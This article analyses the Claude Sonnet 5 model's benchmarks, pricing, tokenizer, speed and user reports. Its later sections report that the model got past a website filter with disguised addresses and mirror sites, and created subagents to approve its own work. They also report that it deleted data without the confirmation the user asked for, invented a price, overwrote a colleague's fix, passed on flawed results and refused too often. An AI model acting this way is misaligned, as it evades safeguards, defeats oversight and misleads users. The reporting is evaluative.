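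A judge then compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which. In an earlier version of the test, the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis turns the choices into Elo ratings, and Sonnet 5's rating is 223 points above Sonnet 4.6's. The expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−223/400)) ≈ 78%

Sonnet 5 is only three points above Opus 4.8, which gives an expected win rate of 50.4%, effectively a coin toss.

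Actual win rates may differ from these predictions, as they did in Anthropic's finance test. But the gaps between the three models' ratings are almost the same in both tests, even though Artificial Analysis used different tasks and a different harness. This makes it less likely that the finance result depended on Opus 4.8 grading its own work.

Models that tie on this test may still differ on others. In February, Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on the previous version of GDPval-AA, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found it within the margin of error of Opus 4.6, then the current Opus model. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.6 led by 7.4 points on Toolathlon, where every step has to be right.

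AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, tests longer projects. Industry experts designed them to resemble several weeks of work, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. A panel of AI models compares the results in pairs, and the grading also includes a rubric, a list of criteria that the work should meet. Sonnet 5's rating is 1393 and Opus 4.8's is 1352, so Sonnet 5's expected win rate is

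1 / (1 + 10^(−41/400)) ≈ 56%

Anthropic calls this a statistical tie. Ratings also change as new models are added to the comparison. Fable 5, for example, fell from 1586 points in June to 1574 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Sonnet 5 beat Opus 4.8 on the rubric and on the quality of its analysis, but did slightly worse on presentation. If attractive documents had misled the judges, the opposite pattern would be more likely. This is some evidence against the suspicion, raised by the finance test, that Sonnet 5's work only looks as good as Opus 4.8's. Sonnet 5 also took more than three times as many turns, which probably helped.

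### Business workflows with exact checks

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software connects business apps. Each task places the agent in a simulated company that uses apps such as Slack and a customer database, and gives it a single instruction. In an invented example, the agent is told to transfer a customer's account to a new manager. It has to work out which commands to use, avoid confusing the customer with another who has a similar name, read the company's rules on who can manage large accounts, and finally update every app that lists the old manager.

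A script checks the final state of the apps, and the agent fails if any required change is missing. The tasks on Zapier's leaderboard are private.

Sonnet 5 completed 13.5% of the workflows, and Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.3%. This is a much larger relative gain than on Toolathlon, which also tests work across several apps. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain because the tasks are held out. Low scores aren't limited to Claude models, as Anthropic lists 12.9% for GPT-5.5 and 14.5% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

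### Coding requests from Cursor

CursorBench consists of real coding tasks from Cursor's own staff and from outside users. Cursor runs them in the same harness that its customers use, so the conditions are closer to ordinary work than those of most coding tests. Sonnet 5 closed 82% of the gap:

(61.2 − 49) / (63.8 − 49) = 12.2 / 14.8 ≈ 82%

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were very similar, but on SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 closed less than half of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. CursorBench is probably the better guide to everyday coding, because SWE-bench Pro has broken tasks and leaked fixes.

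### Code that a maintainer would accept

FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's patch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by the research organisation METR that found that models with high scores on older tests often write patches that maintainers would reject. They worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to create 150 tasks, and each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task.

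The maintainers marked some of their criteria as blockers, meaning they would not accept a patch that failed one, for example by introducing a bug or changing unrelated files. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

One task in a C++ project is to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed how the function prints warnings, only the first line of these warnings would change. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

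Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid some of the faults in SWE-bench. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the agent's code, so that a good solution doesn't fail just for giving a function a different name. In another check, they run the agent's own tests on the original code, where the tests should fail. Tests that pass there don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

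The full set of 150 tasks is called Extended. Main is the hardest 100, and Diamond is the hardest 50. Cognition runs each model five times at each available effort level and reports the average at the model's best level.

Anthropic gives scores of 38.8 for Sonnet 5 and 15.1 for Sonnet 4.6 but doesn't name the subset. In the same row it gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.5, which is that model's score on Main according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic's figures are therefore almost certainly for Main, where Opus 4.8 scored 34.3:

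(38.8 − 15.1) / (34.3 − 15.1) = 23.7 / 19.2 ≈ 123%

Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 on the Diamond subset. That score is not comparable with Sonnet 5's 38.8, which comes from a different subset, so the gap does not mean that Sonnet 5 is nearly three times as good.

Cognition (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 scored 53.8 on Extended and Opus 4.8 scored 51.8. Sonnet 5 passed every blocker in 57.6% of its attempts, and those patches earned an average of 93% of the available marks (53.8 ÷ 57.6). Most of the marks it lost were therefore for failing blockers, and only a few were for minor faults in otherwise acceptable patches.

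Sonnet 5's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 on Main could easily be chance, because with 100 tasks the standard error of the difference is up to 6.8 points. Its gain over Sonnet 4.6 is about four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

Another reason for caution is that an agent might find the original fix online, since the tasks are private but come from real changes to public projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the next version gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting such sources. When Cognition published Sonnet 5's score, it warned that the rankings might change slightly. A few disqualified runs could reverse a lead of two to five points but would hardly affect a gain of 23.7.

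### Building integrations and diagnosing failures

Mercor's *Claude Sonnet 5 earns #3 spot on APEX-SWE* reports another near-tie in software engineering, with Sonnet 5 at 43.7% and Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. The models differ more when the scores are split by APEX-SWE's two kinds of task, which are integration (making several services work together) and observability (tracing a failure through logs and other records).

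Sonnet 5 scored 54.3% on integration and 33.0% on observability, and its overall score is the average of the two. Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% on observability, about ten points higher. If its overall score is also a simple average, it scored about 47.3% on integration, seven points lower than Sonnet 5. The two models are not interchangeable for a team that mostly needs to find the causes of failures.

### Where Vals AI and Anthropic disagree

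Vals AI tested Sonnet 5 on release day, using max effort for every test except Terminal-Bench. On the Vals Index, an average of several tests, Sonnet 5's score was 83% of the way from Sonnet 4.6's to Opus 4.8's. It beat Opus 4.7 by 2.5 points there, but scored lower than Opus 4.7 on the Artificial Analysis index.

The choice of tests probably explains this difference, because almost all of the gain Vals AI measured came from coding. The largest gain was on Vibe Code Bench, in which an agent builds a web application from a written description. Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.2% and Sonnet 5 scored 86.9%.

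On SWE-bench Verified, however, the two testers disagree about whether Sonnet 5 improved at all:

| Tester | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 79.6% | 85.2% | +5.6 |
| Vals AI | 77.5% | 75.5% | −2.0 |

The drop that Vals AI found is about ten tasks out of 500, which could be chance. The 9.7-point difference between Vals AI's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 5 is nearly four standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Their scores for Sonnet 4.6 differ by only about two points. Something in Vals AI's setup must have lowered Sonnet 5's score, or something in Anthropic's must have raised it.

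A tighter limit on turns or time could have this effect, since Sonnet 5 tends to work for longer than Sonnet 4.6. Vals AI suggests instead that the model improved at work over many steps but not at writing a patch in one go. This fits the result on Vibe Code Bench but doesn't explain why Anthropic found a gain on SWE-bench Verified. The disagreement makes Anthropic's 85.2% a poor guide to how Sonnet 5 will do in another harness.

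Vals AI also found much less progress in finance than Anthropic did. Sonnet 5 scored 1.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on CorpFin v2 and 0.9 points higher on Finance Agent, whereas in Anthropic's finance test it won 69% of its comparisons with the older model.

Safety filters may have reduced the measured gain on CorpFin. Sonnet 5 refused 15 of the 858 tasks, mostly because of a warning about biology. If Vals AI counted refusals as wrong, and Sonnet 5 would otherwise have answered those tasks as well as the rest, the refusals lowered its score by about 1.2 points. Without them, its gain would be about 2.5 points, still only slightly more than the standard error.

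Mercor found larger gains on APEX-Agents, which tests long professional tasks. Sonnet 5's Pass@1 rose from 26.2% to 35.5% on investment banking analyst tasks and from 24.0% to 39.9% on management consulting tasks. The contrast with CorpFin fits Vals AI's view that Sonnet 5 improved most at work with many steps.

The third field in APEX-Agents is corporate law. Sonnet 5 gained 8.8 points overall, less than it gained in either of the other two fields, so it must have gained even less in law. If the three fields count equally, it gained only about one point in law, similar to the gain Anthropic measured on Harvey's public legal tasks.

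## What a task costs at each effort level

A Sonnet 5 token costs 40% as much as an Opus 4.8 token, so Sonnet 5 is cheaper for a task if it uses less than 2.5 times as many tokens, assuming both models use the same mix of input and output. It stays under that limit on most of the tests with published costs, but probably not on very hard terminal tasks.

Several early comparisons found that Sonnet 5 cost more than Opus 4.8. They used a price that Anthropic had announced but never charged.

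### Prices and caching

Anthropic charges one rate for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). These are the prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 6.25 | 0.50 |

Anthropic released Sonnet 5 at an introductory price of $2/$10 and planned to raise it to $3/$15 on 1 September. On 10 August, it made the lower price permanent and edited its announcement to match. Anthropic and outside testers had already published cost comparisons at $3/$15.

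The cache prices matter a lot for agents, which reread the whole conversation on every turn. Anthropic's cache stores text the model has already processed. Storing it costs 25% more than ordinary input, but rereading it costs 90% less.

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation with Sonnet 5. Over 50 turns, storing the new text costs $0.25 and rereading the old text costs $0.49, for a total of $0.74, excluding output. Over 100 turns, storing costs $0.50 and rereading costs $1.98, for a total of $2.48. Doubling the number of turns more than triples the cost because the model has a longer conversation to reread on each later turn.

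### The new tokenizer

A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens. Sonnet 5 has a new one, and Anthropic tells developers that the same text produces about 30% more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6. A price cut of a third therefore saves much less than a third:

2/3 × 1.30 ≈ 0.87

The same text costs about 13% less on Sonnet 5 than on Sonnet 4.6. At $3/$15, it would have cost 30% more.

The increase depends on the language. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted the tokens in three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in a long Python file. The last column below applies the permanent price to his counts.

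| Text | Tokens, relative to Sonnet 4.6 | Cost of the same text, relative to Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 | 5% less |
| Spanish | 1.33 | 11% less |
| Python | 1.27 | 15% less |
| Chinese | 1.01 | 33% less |

One document per language is a small sample, but it shows that someone who works mainly in English saves very little per page.

Opus 4.8 probably has the same tokenizer as Sonnet 5. Willison didn't test Opus 4.8, but he found that Opus 4.7's counts were only five or six tokens higher than Sonnet 5's on every document, whether the document had 3,000 tokens or 56,000. This small, fixed difference suggests that the two models split text the same way. Opus 4.8 was released between them, and Anthropic is unlikely to have gone back to the old tokenizer for one release.

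If so, token counts for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are directly comparable, but counts for Sonnet 4.6 need adjusting. Both Sonnets have a million-token context window, but Sonnet 5's holds about 23% less text.

### More turns at max effort

At max effort, Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Most of that increase could come from the change in tokenizer. If the same text now takes 30% more tokens, Sonnet 5 wrote only about 8% more text (1.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.08).

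The number of turns changed much more. On GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, the two tests of office work, Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 183 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8. These tasks leave a lot of room for extra work, since each one involves hundreds of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, and allows up to 500 turns, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026).

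The difference from Opus 4.8 is smaller on other tests. On Toolathlon, Anthropic counted an average of 26.0 turns for Sonnet 5 and 24.5 for Opus 4.8. On CursorBench 3.2, Cursor counted 86 steps for Sonnet 5 and 44 for Opus 4.8.

In Cursor's figures, Sonnet 5 at max effort wrote about 93,000 output tokens per task, 30% more than Opus 4.8. Output made up only 22% of Sonnet 5's cost, and input made up the rest. After adjusting for price, Sonnet 5 used about 2.1 times as much input as Opus 4.8, so comparing output tokens alone would badly understate how much more Sonnet 5 uses.

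### The cost of an average index task

Artificial Analysis (2026) also publishes a cost per task for its Intelligence Index, which is the total cost of running a model on the index, including cached input, divided by the number of tasks. The tasks range from single science questions to long agentic tasks, so this average doesn't predict the cost of any one of them.

In June, an average task cost $2.29 with Sonnet 5 at max effort, at prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* puts the average at $1.97 for Opus 4.8 and about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6. On these figures, Sonnet 5 cost about 16% more than Opus 4.8 and nearly twice as much as Sonnet 4.6.

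Cache prices are fixed multiples of the input price, so all of Sonnet 5's rates are a third lower at $2/$10. The same usage therefore costs

$2.29 × 2/3 ≈ $1.53

which is 22% less than Opus 4.8.

The amount of work Sonnet 5 did is the same in both calculations. Dividing each model's cost by its input price gives a rough measure of usage:

(2.29 / 3) / (1.97 / 5) ≈ 1.9

Weighted by price, Sonnet 5 used about 1.9 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8. At $3/$15, it would have cost more than Opus 4.8, because it is cheaper at that price only if it uses less than 1.67 times as many tokens. At $2/$10 that limit rises to 2.5 times, so Sonnet 5 cost less.

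Artificial Analysis published the same $1.53 per task for Sonnet 5 on 24 July, more than two weeks before Anthropic made the price permanent. It also lowered its figure for Opus 4.8 from $1.97 to $1.80, although that model's price hadn't changed. This reduces Sonnet 5's saving over Opus 4.8 from 22% to 15%. Costs per task seem to be less stable than scores. On AA-Briefcase, for example, Fable 5's cost per task fell from over $31 in June to $22.30 in July.

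The firm's current page for Sonnet 5 lists the $2/$10 price. It also lists a price of $1.54 per million tokens for a fixed mix of cached input, new input and output. This is not the cost of a task, and its closeness to $1.53 is a coincidence.

The Decoder accused Anthropic of raising the real price while leaving the token price unchanged, and pointed out that Opus 4.7 had also come with a new tokenizer. The permanent price cut addresses part of this complaint, but Sonnet 5 still costs about 27% more than Sonnet 4.6 for an average index task at max effort, while scoring six points higher on the index.

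### Five effort levels on CursorBench

Both models cost the most to run at max effort. Cursor's results for version 3.2 give the score and average cost at all five levels. The Sonnet 5 costs are based on $3/$15 because Cursor adjusted the model's price only later. The table also shows them at $2/$10.

| Effort | Sonnet 5 score | Sonnet 5 cost at $3/$15 | Sonnet 5 cost at $2/$10 | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 cost |
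|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.7% | $1.30 | $0.87 | 53.1% | $2.02 |
| Medium | 52.4% | $2.16 | $1.44 | 56.1% | $2.81 |
| High | 56.9% | $3.19 | $2.13 | 58.0% | $3.15 |
| Xhigh | 58.7% | $4.16 | $2.77 | 59.4% | $4.50 |
| Max | 61.5% | $6.45 | $4.30 | 62.3% | $5.77 |

At $3/$15, there was little reason to choose Sonnet 5 for this work. Opus 4.8 at high effort scored 1.1 points more than Sonnet 5 at high effort and cost four cents less. Opus 4.8 at low effort also scored higher and cost less than Sonnet 5 at medium effort. Sonnet 5's one clear advantage was that its low setting cost less than any Opus 4.8 setting.

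At $2/$10, Sonnet 5 is better value than Opus 4.8 at almost every point. At xhigh, it scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 at high and costs 12% less. At max, it scores 2.1 points higher than Opus 4.8 at xhigh and costs 4% less. Based on linear interpolation between its settings, Sonnet 5 matches each of Opus 4.8's first four scores for 20–30% less. Opus 4.8's top score of 62.3% is 0.8 points higher than Sonnet 5's, a difference small enough to be chance.

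These savings are much smaller than the 60% difference in token prices. They also depend on choosing the right effort level, because the same setting gives different scores on the two models. A customer who moves from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 and leaves effort at low saves 57% but loses 5.4 points. At high, the default setting, the customer saves 32% and loses 1.1 points. Going from high to max on Sonnet 5 doubles the cost and adds 4.6 points.

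Newer models soon offered better value than either. On the same version of the test, Opus 5 at low effort scored 62.8% for $2.55. In October, Cursor reported results for version 4.0, which has longer tasks. Sonnet 5 at max effort scored 34.1% for $7.17, while Sonnet 5.5 at medium scored 39.2% for $0.52.

### Anthropic's cost charts

Anthropic published charts of score against cost for four tests. For FrontierCode and CursorBench, it calculated Sonnet 5's costs at $3/$15, according to its system card. Sonnet 5's costs are now a third lower than those two charts show, while the costs for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 need no correction. Both charts thus make Sonnet 5 look like worse value than it is. The correction matters most on FrontierCode, where Sonnet 5's best score is already slightly above Opus 4.8's.

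In the system card's BrowseComp chart, the curves of accuracy against cost for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 roughly coincide. Both models run at max effort, and the chart varies the number of tokens they can use. The caption doesn't give the token prices used to calculate the costs. If Anthropic used $3/$15 for Sonnet 5 here too, the model now reaches the same accuracy as Opus 4.8 for about a third less. If it used $2/$10, the two models are about equally good value for web search.

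Sonnet 5 doesn't match Opus 4.8's best score on OSWorld-Verified. Vellum describes the two models as covering a single range, with Sonnet 5 at the cheaper end and Opus 4.8 at the more accurate end. Customers who can accept a few more failures can therefore save money with Sonnet 5.

In its announcement, Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 "a strict improvement over Sonnet 4.6" on the BrowseComp and OSWorld-Verified charts, meaning that it scores higher at any given cost. Sonnet 5's higher average cost on the Artificial Analysis index does not contradict this, because that figure compares both models at max effort. Sonnet 5 at medium effort can cost less than Sonnet 4.6 at max, and Anthropic says its cost efficiency improved substantially at medium.

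### Hard tasks can cost more

On hard tasks, Sonnet 5 can exceed the 2.5-fold limit. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs that Snorkel AI reported, it used 3.4 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8. If both models had the same mix of input, output and cached tokens, Sonnet 5's run would have cost

3.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1.35

times as much as Opus 4.8's. Sonnet 5 also solved only about half as many tasks, so each solved task would have cost about 2.6 times as much.

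The real ratio is probably lower, because longer runs reread more cached text, which may have made Sonnet 5's average token cheaper than assumed here. But even if the two runs had cost the same, each solved task would have cost nearly twice as much with Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns about this situation in its guidance on choosing a model.

### Speed

Sonnet 5 had no clear speed advantage over Opus 4.8, although smaller models are often faster. In June, Artificial Analysis measured Opus 4.8 at 85 output tokens per second at max effort. It measured Sonnet 5, also at max effort, at 70 in *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, 79 in a later comparison and 101 on its current page. A model's speed depends on its servers and how busy they are, so measurements from different months are only a rough guide.

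Sonnet 5 also writes more tokens per task. On CursorBench at high effort, it would need about 6.5 minutes to write its output at 101 tokens per second, or 9.4 minutes at 70. Opus 4.8 would need 6.6 minutes at 85. These estimates exclude the time tools take to run, which adds more for a model that takes more turns.

Artificial Analysis (2026) estimates time per task on AA-Briefcase from a model's token use, its typical output speed and the recorded running time of its tools. Tools account for only about 12% of the total, and the model spends most of the time processing and generating text. Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes per task in June and 24.1 minutes in July.

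Effort level affects how long a user waits more than the choice of model does. In Artificial Analysis's measurements, Sonnet 5 took 1.5 seconds to begin its answer at low effort, 2.1 at medium, 4.7 at high, 15 at xhigh and 121 at max. At its current speed, it can write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning in the two minutes before a max-effort answer begins.

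## Reports from people who used the model

Anthropic said in its announcement that Sonnet 5 finishes complex tasks where earlier Sonnet models stopped short, and that it checks its own output without being asked. Most benchmarks barely capture either behavior, because an agent that gives up after ten minutes gets the same zero as one that works for two hours and gets the answer wrong.

In the available accounts, users mostly agree that Sonnet 5 is persistent but disagree about whether the persistence is worth the wait. Anthropic's own tests show that the model sometimes submits results despite having evidence that they may be wrong.

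### Early-access partners

Anthropic bases both claims on feedback from early-access partners, companies that try a model before its release. THE Journal's *Anthropic Intros Lower-Cost Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) includes an account from Daniel Shepard, a senior engineer at Zapier, one of these partners. He said Sonnet 5 updated account tiers in Salesforce, a customer database, and then sent a launch announcement to enterprise contacts, all without stalling. He called the model a no-brainer for day-to-day automation.

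An agent might stop partway through a task like this, updating the database without making the announcement. Shepard's account shows that Sonnet 5 can finish such a job, but Zapier also runs a benchmark, AutomationBench, that is a better guide to how often it does. Sonnet 5 completed only 13.5% of the workflows in that benchmark.

Fabian Hedin, co-founder of the app-building platform Lovable, said that Sonnet 5 cleanly and consistently rejects unsafe requests, which he considers as important as its ability to build software. THE Journal reports no specific task as the basis for this judgement.

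Anthropic chooses both who gets early access and which comments to publish. *Behind the model launch*, Anthropic's account of early testing for Opus 4.6, says that not all the feedback was glowing and that testers influence which version the company ships. Hedin also appears in it, praising Opus 4.6 for its design quality. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 announcement calls the partners' feedback "consistent" and mentions no complaints. Many partners, like Cursor and Cognition, sell products that run on Claude.

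### Complaints from pilot users

The system card lists complaints about early versions of Sonnet 5, which Anthropic gave to its own staff and to outside pilot users. Staff said that the model refused too many requests and could be preachy, especially with thinking turned off. They also said that it hedged too much on factual questions, was too quick to suspect prompt injection (an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads), and followed instructions too literally when they were probably irrelevant or accidental.

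Outside users reported occasional hallucinations and "overeager workarounds" when someone had deliberately withheld a tool. The workarounds may result from persistence, since an agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles may also do so when they are there on purpose.

Anthropic's automated monitoring found similar behaviour. In rare cases during evaluations, Sonnet 5 disguised web addresses or used mirror sites to try to get around a network filter that blocked certain websites, and some attempts succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say which evaluations these were. If they included web-search tests such as BrowseComp, the blocklists gave less protection against leaked answers than they seemed to, though rare cases could hardly explain Sonnet 5's 8.5-point gain on BrowseComp.

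The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. This is less reassuring than usual because Anthropic's staff had used Sonnet 5 very little outside evaluations.

Anthropic says none of the feedback was entirely new compared with earlier models, and doesn't report how many people made each complaint. Some complaints also conflict with Anthropic's measurements. For example, staff thought the model refused too often, but the behavioural audit found about the same rate of unnecessary refusals as for Sonnet 4.6.

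### Honest reports of finished work

Someone who leaves an agent alone for two hours won't see mistakes as they happen and may have only its final report to judge the work by, so it matters a great deal whether the agent admits its failures.

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and reports 10 of its 20 failures. It presents the other 90 tasks as finished, but 10 of them, or 11%, are wrong. If it reports 18 failures instead, only 2 of the 82 tasks it presents as finished, or about 2%, are wrong. That makes it safer to run unsupervised than an agent that gets 90 tasks right but reports none of its failures, since 10% of the tasks that agent presents as finished are wrong.

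Anthropic measured this kind of honesty in its behavioural audit. In about 2,900 sessions per model, an AI model put the tested model into simulated situations, and Mythos Preview scored the transcripts. The scores cover, among other faults, false claims that a task is complete, failures to mention careless actions, and misrepresentations of what a file contains. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of these measures, but somewhat worse than Opus 4.8 on the audit as a whole.

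The audit scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often Sonnet 5 misleads people in ordinary use. Many of the scenarios are deliberately extreme, and the judge scores nearly every session for every fault, even those unlikely to arise in it. In about 6% of transcripts, Sonnet 5 also wrote that it suspected it was being tested, significantly more often than earlier models did, and it may behave better when it suspects this.

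Another test checks whether a model passes on flawed results. The agent analyses data with a small program that mishandles some of it, for instance by replacing broken measurements with zero. If 90 working sensors average 20 degrees and 10 broken ones count as zero, the program gives an average of 18 degrees. The agent should correct the figure or warn the user.

Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on this test but better than earlier models. In the most common failure, the model identifies questionable logic in the program but reports the numbers anyway. This is particularly bad for unattended work, because the user gets a plausible figure without a warning about the logic.

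Two related tests have figures for all three models:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience: wrong answers, share of all questions | 35.0% | 26.5% | 21.2% |
| AA-Omniscience: wrong answers, share of questions attempted | 42% | 36% | 27% |
| MASK: contradicts its own belief under pressure | 13.3% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions without letting the model look anything up. The second row is calculated from the wrong-answer rates and net scores that Anthropic reports. Sonnet 5 gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.6 because it declined to answer more often. It got 46.9% of the questions right, compared with about 49% for Sonnet 4.6 and 58% for Opus 4.8.

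MASK establishes what a model believes, then uses a prompt to pressure it to say something else. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate of lying on this test. Its 3-point advantage over Opus 4.8 is probably real, since it is about three standard errors with 904 prompts. However, Opus 4.8 did better on the flawed-results test, which measures whether a model volunteers that a job went badly rather than whether it resists pressure to lie.

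### Shortcuts that matter when nobody is watching

In this part of the audit, Anthropic was most concerned that Sonnet 5 sometimes bypassed human approval. It created subagents (agents that handle part of a job for another agent) to approve its own work, or deleted information even though the user had asked to confirm first. Anthropic describes this as rare but slightly more common than in its more capable models.

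Transcripts from the model's training contain more examples. In one, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters and wanted only the dollar figure. The model couldn't look up the prices and acknowledged in its reasoning that it was speculating, but it answered "$8,400.00" without warning the user. In another, it overwrote a colleague's code fix without asking because it considered the changes not "real".

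Anthropic saw a clear increase in fabricated information when it reviewed these transcripts, but its audit found that the finished model invents missing inputs less than Sonnet 4.6 does. Later training may have reduced the problem, or the two reviews may have covered different situations. Anyone who leaves Sonnet 5 to work alone would be wise to limit what it can delete and let it answer "I couldn't find this".

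### Both Sonnets on the same code reviews

The most useful outside account comes from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. In *Claude Sonnet 5 review*, Flores and Vijay (2026) gave Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 the same pull requests (proposed changes to a program) with known bugs. They measured the share of bugs each model found and its precision (the share of its comments that pointed to real problems).

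| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | about 63% | 50–51% |
| Precision | about 29% | 38–40% |

Sonnet 5 raised fewer false alarms than Sonnet 4.6 but missed more bugs. If each correct comment identified one bug, for every 100 bugs Sonnet 4.6 would write about 217 comments, 154 of them false alarms. Sonnet 5 would write about 130, 79 of them false alarms, but would miss 12 or 13 more bugs. A team that ignores its reviewer because so many of its comments are false alarms might accept more missed bugs, but a team reviewing payment software probably shouldn't.

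Higher effort roughly doubled the cost but barely changed the share of bugs found on the strict measure. At high effort, Sonnet 5 wrote almost 80% more minor criticisms than Sonnet 4.6, which offsets some of the reduction in noise.

Flores and Vijay don't say how many bugs the set contained. If it contained 100, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so chance could explain a gap of 12 or 13 points. They also write that Sonnet 5 reviews code nearly as well as flagship models such as Opus, but give no figures.

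Their experience of writing code with Sonnet 5 supports Anthropic's claim about self-checking. They found that it tends to write tests first, then write the feature, and then run everything, whereas Sonnet 4.6 tends to leave tests until later. They also gave it an open-ended task of running simulations and improving the results, and it was still working without help when they came back from a meal. This illustrates persistence well, but they don't report trying the same task with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

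The same habits are a nuisance on small jobs. When asked for a minor change, Sonnet 5 may add helper functions and a test file longer than the feature. Flores and Vijay found it slower than Sonnet 4.6 and advise teams that make many tiny changes under time pressure to wait before switching.

### First public reactions

Many of the first opinions came from people who hadn't used the model. About two hours after the announcement, commenters on Hacker News were mostly discussing prices, charts and Anthropic's strategy. Several concluded that Opus 4.8 was better value than Sonnet 5 above medium effort. They were probably looking at the first BrowseComp chart, which Anthropic replaced later that day.

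One developer preferred Sonnet 4.6 for collaborative work and worried that a more agentic model would do too much, even with strict instructions. This was a prediction, but it matches what Flores and Vijay saw on small tasks.

Other people posted impressions after a few hours of use. One user trusted Sonnet 5 more than Opus 4.8 to avoid taking the wrong approach, while another said Sonnet 5 failed badly even on moderately difficult tasks. Such posts can show how a model fails and what work it suits, but not how often it fails or which model is better, because each person chose different tasks and effort settings, and people are more likely to post when something delights or annoys them.

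Users who liked Sonnet 5 often mentioned speed. One said Opus 4.8 was too slow for him to stay absorbed in his work, and he would happily give Sonnet 5 more guidance if it meant less waiting. Giving more guidance works best for someone who knows the subject well enough to spot mistakes early. Measurements show no clear difference in how fast the two models write, so these users may have been comparing different effort levels, or tasks on which Sonnet 5 thinks less.

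Several users saw Sonnet 5 as a subagent, with a stronger model planning and assigning the work. After eight hours with Sonnet 5, Rajiv Poddar found that it couldn't manage his other agents as well as Opus could.

Yoav Tzfati liked Sonnet 5's writing but caught a couple of errors that he was sure Opus wouldn't have made. Another user ran a few tests at max effort and found that Sonnet 5 took more than twice as long to think as Opus 4.8.

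The complaint about long reasoning is better supported than most. Flores and Vijay noticed that Sonnet 5 often second-guesses its plans, and Anthropic found many long passages of indecision in the training transcripts. In one, the model repeatedly counted the lines in a diagram without settling on a number.

### What businesses paid for

Willison cites Ramp's data on the bills of 70,000 companies that use its credit cards, which gives a rough picture of how many switched to Sonnet 5. In July, Sonnet 5's first full month, it accounted for 3.6% of their spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 8.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 28.0% for Opus 4.8.

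These shares understate how much companies used Sonnet 5, because its tokens are cheaper. Dividing each share by the model's input price gives a fairer comparison:

(3.6 / 2) / (8.3 / 3) ≈ 0.65

If companies used the same mix of input and output with each model, they bought about 65% as many Sonnet 5 tokens as Sonnet 4.6 tokens, or about half as much text after adjusting for the new tokenizer. On the same assumption, they bought about a third as many Sonnet 5 tokens as Opus 4.8 tokens.

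The slow start doesn't necessarily mean companies tried Sonnet 5 and disliked it. In July they still expected its price to rise in September, and replacing a model in a working product takes testing. *Claude Sonnet 5 Launch Analysis* (2026), by the cloud consultancy Caylent, was updated in late August and still advised companies to try the model on their own code before relying on it.
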